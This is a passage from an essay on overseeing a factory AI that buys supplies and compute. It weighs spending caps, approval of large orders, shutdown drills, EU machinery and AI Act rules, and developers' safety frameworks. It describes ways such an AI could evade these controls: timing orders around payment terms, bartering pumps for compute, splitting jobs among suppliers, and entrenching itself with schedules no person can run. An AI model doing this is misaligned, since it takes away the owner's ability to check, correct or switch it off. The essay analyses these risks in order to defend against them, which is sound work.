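An adviser is also easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could write a short script that queries the adviser for the order most likely to keep deliveries on time, places that order and repeats the process. The combined system would pursue on-time deliveries even though the adviser has no goals, and it would raise the same questions about compute and control. The design's safety depends on what the owner connects the adviser to, and an owner who is in a hurry has a reason to use such a script.

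Bengio and co-authors suggest a compromise in which a Scientist AI checks an ordinary agent. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that each proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The limit would have to be very low. Even if it were one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful action in a year would be about 14% if each of the factory AI's 146,000 yearly decisions carried that much risk. The check also requires a definition of harm that covers more than broken machines, and accurate estimates in situations that nobody has seen. But it would preserve most of the agent's speed, so a factory owner is more likely to accept it than an AI that only advises.

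### Spending caps

Managers have long limited what their subordinates can spend, and these limits work even when no one knows what the subordinates want. A spending cap makes it harder for the AI to buy compute or outside work (premise 5) and to finance its own growth (premise 6). If the bank enforces the cap and the AI can't change it, the AI can't get around it by arranging payments cleverly.

The AI could still obtain more than the cap is meant to allow. If suppliers wait 60 days for payment, an AI that may pay out $6 million a month could order $20 million of goods before the first bill came due. Orders should therefore count toward the cap when the AI places them. The AI could also trade pumps for computing time. At $210 each, a thousand pumps are worth 84,000 processor-hours, more than four times what the monthly cloud budget buys. The bank would see no payment, but an independent stock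 count would show that the pumps were gone.

A single spending limit is also much weaker than a separate limit for each kind of purchase. The $6 million is meant for castings, bolts and bearings, and the AI needs very little of it for processors, new machines or consultants. With separate limits, it couldn't spend a month's castings budget on compute, and it would have to ask the owner if it needed a new lathe. Anyone who raises a limit after a good year should first check what the AI bought with the last increase.

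### Approval of large orders

Requiring a person to approve some of the AI's actions removes part of the authority in premise 1, and it takes less time than reviewing everything. Suppose 20 orders a month exceed $100,000 and total $4.5 million, three quarters of the purchasing budget. A manager who spent an hour on each would need 20 hours a month to check them.

The remaining $1.5 million would go through unchecked, and so could a large job that the AI split among 30 machine shops. Adding up orders by purpose would expose the split job, as long as someone other than the AI assigned the purposes.

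Rare problems are hard for any reviewer to judge. If one large order in 500 is bad, the manager will see a bad one about every two years. Suppose the manager catches 90% of bad orders and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. About 85% of rejections would then be mistakes, and the owner would hear complaints about nearly every one.

A highly capable AI makes this worse because it also writes the explanation for each order. Even a truthful explanation of a complicated purchase can be too hard to judge in an hour. The manager would do better to get quotes directly from suppliers and to refuse any order whose purpose the manager can't restate. That rule would reject some good orders, for the same reason that MONA would lose some good moves.

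### Shutdown

Shutting down the AI is the most direct answer to premise 6. It should work at an early stage, since either the owner or the developer can cut off the AI's processors. But an owner will switch the AI off only if the factory can run without it.

The factory makes about 1,300 pumps a day, and each sells for $60 more than its parts cost. If people could run the plant at half speed, a day without the AI would cost about $40,000. Four practice days a year would cost $160,000, less than 2% of the annual profit, and would show whether the staff still know how to schedule the lathes. If people couldn't run the plant at all, the owner would hesitate at every alarm, especially since most would be false.

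An AI can make itself hard to switch off without resisting shutdown. It might find a schedule that saves 3% but that no person can follow, and after a year of such improvements nobody could take over from it. An AI that expected a shutdown to interfere with its objective would have another reason to choose such schedules. The owner could require the AI to keep ready a simpler schedule that people can run, and use it on the practice days.

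Switching off the AI also doesn't cancel what it has already arranged. The foundry keeps melting iron for the last order, and 30 machine shops keep making brackets until somebody tells them to stop. The owner therefore needs a list of open orders and running programs that doesn't depend on the AI's records. A tested shutdown is probably the best protection against one factory AI that has just begun to misbehave. It would do much less against copies in thousands of factories whose owners all had to agree that something was wrong.

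### European rules for machines

In December 2026, new machines in the European Union still come under a directive from 2006. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on January 20, 2027, and includes rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour," meaning that machine learning can change how they act. Machines lawfully put on the market before that date can stay on it, so the pump factory could keep its 200 old ones.

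Under the regulation, the control system of a self-evolving machine must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and nothing may prevent it from stopping after a stop command. Learning must not change its settings in ways that could create a hazard. Software-based safety systems must record their safety decisions and keep the data for a year. If a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, an outside body must assess it before sale.

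Manufacturers must also consider how a machine's behavior could foreseeably evolve, and what could go wrong when several machines work together as one. These requirements address premise 2 sensibly, at least for individual machines. The rule about a defined task is similar to a legal limit on scope, but it applies to the machine, not to whoever gives it work. A lathe that makes brackets for the factory AI's own purposes is still doing what its manufacturer designed it to do. Like interlocks, the rules mostly protect people near the machine.

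The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added more requirements for machinery. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. But the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, took machines out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. The Act's own high-risk rules begin to apply on December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and on August 2, 2028, to AI in other regulated products.

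Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to the change on behalf of Europe's trade unions. They argue that it leaves workers without equivalent AI-specific protection until the new requirements arrive. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person and doesn't brake, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks, says the aim is to reorganize the obligations, not remove them, and that the general safety requirements still apply.

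The unions are right that the Machinery Regulation has nothing equivalent on data quality or quality management. But the Act's rules for machinery had not yet taken effect and were originally due in August 2027, so workers lose about a year of these protections if the Commission meets its deadline, and more if it doesn't. Delay is a real possibility, since the technical standards meant to explain the Act's requirements are already late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

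### What AI developers promise

The companies that build the most capable models publish frameworks describing which abilities would make them add safeguards. Several early versions treated the ability to gather resources as a danger in itself. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework included a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware.

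Later versions of the companies' frameworks gave autonomous replication less weight. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint that prompts further testing. Google DeepMind's 2025 versions instead covered reasoning skills that could let a model undermine human control. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined autonomous replication and adaptation to include acquiring resources, but placed it among its "research categories," which don't trigger the safeguards that its main categories do. All three companies kept thresholds for AI that could speed up AI research.

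There is a case for that change, because a model that can automate AI research is probably more dangerous than one that can rent a server, and a company can't apply its strictest safeguards to every worrying ability. But a model can fail a test of autonomous replication because it can't do something, such as open a bank account, that the pump factory's owner has already done.

The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds some outside pressure by requiring signatories to assess their most capable models for risks that include loss of control. But the assessment covers the model, and its developer may know very little about which bank accounts and furnaces a customer will connect it to.

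### Between the factory and the developer

If the pump factory were in Europe, the Machinery Regulation would cover a new lathe and the AI Act would cover the developer's general-purpose model. An AI that buys castings, hires machine shops and rents processors is neither a machine nor a model. It would probably count as a safety component only if its failure could endanger people, for example because it sets furnace temperatures directly. The AI Act's high-risk rules might apply to it if it assigned shifts according to employees' individual behavior, but its purchasing would not bring it under those rules.

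Under ordinary law, the owner has to honor contracts the AI makes and may have to pay for damage it causes. But the machinery rules, the developers' frameworks and cloud providers' customer checks don't require the owner to cap the AI's compute, approve its larger orders or practice running the factory without it.

Owners may not take these steps unprompted. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgment of 24 kinds of AI risk. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledge none. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities, a category that includes AI systems that deceive people or spread copies of themselves. A company may manage a risk without writing about it, so the figures don't show how many owners have set limits. They do suggest that few large companies publicly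 discuss this kind of danger. A pump maker with 200 machines has fewer lawyers and engineers than those companies to work on it.
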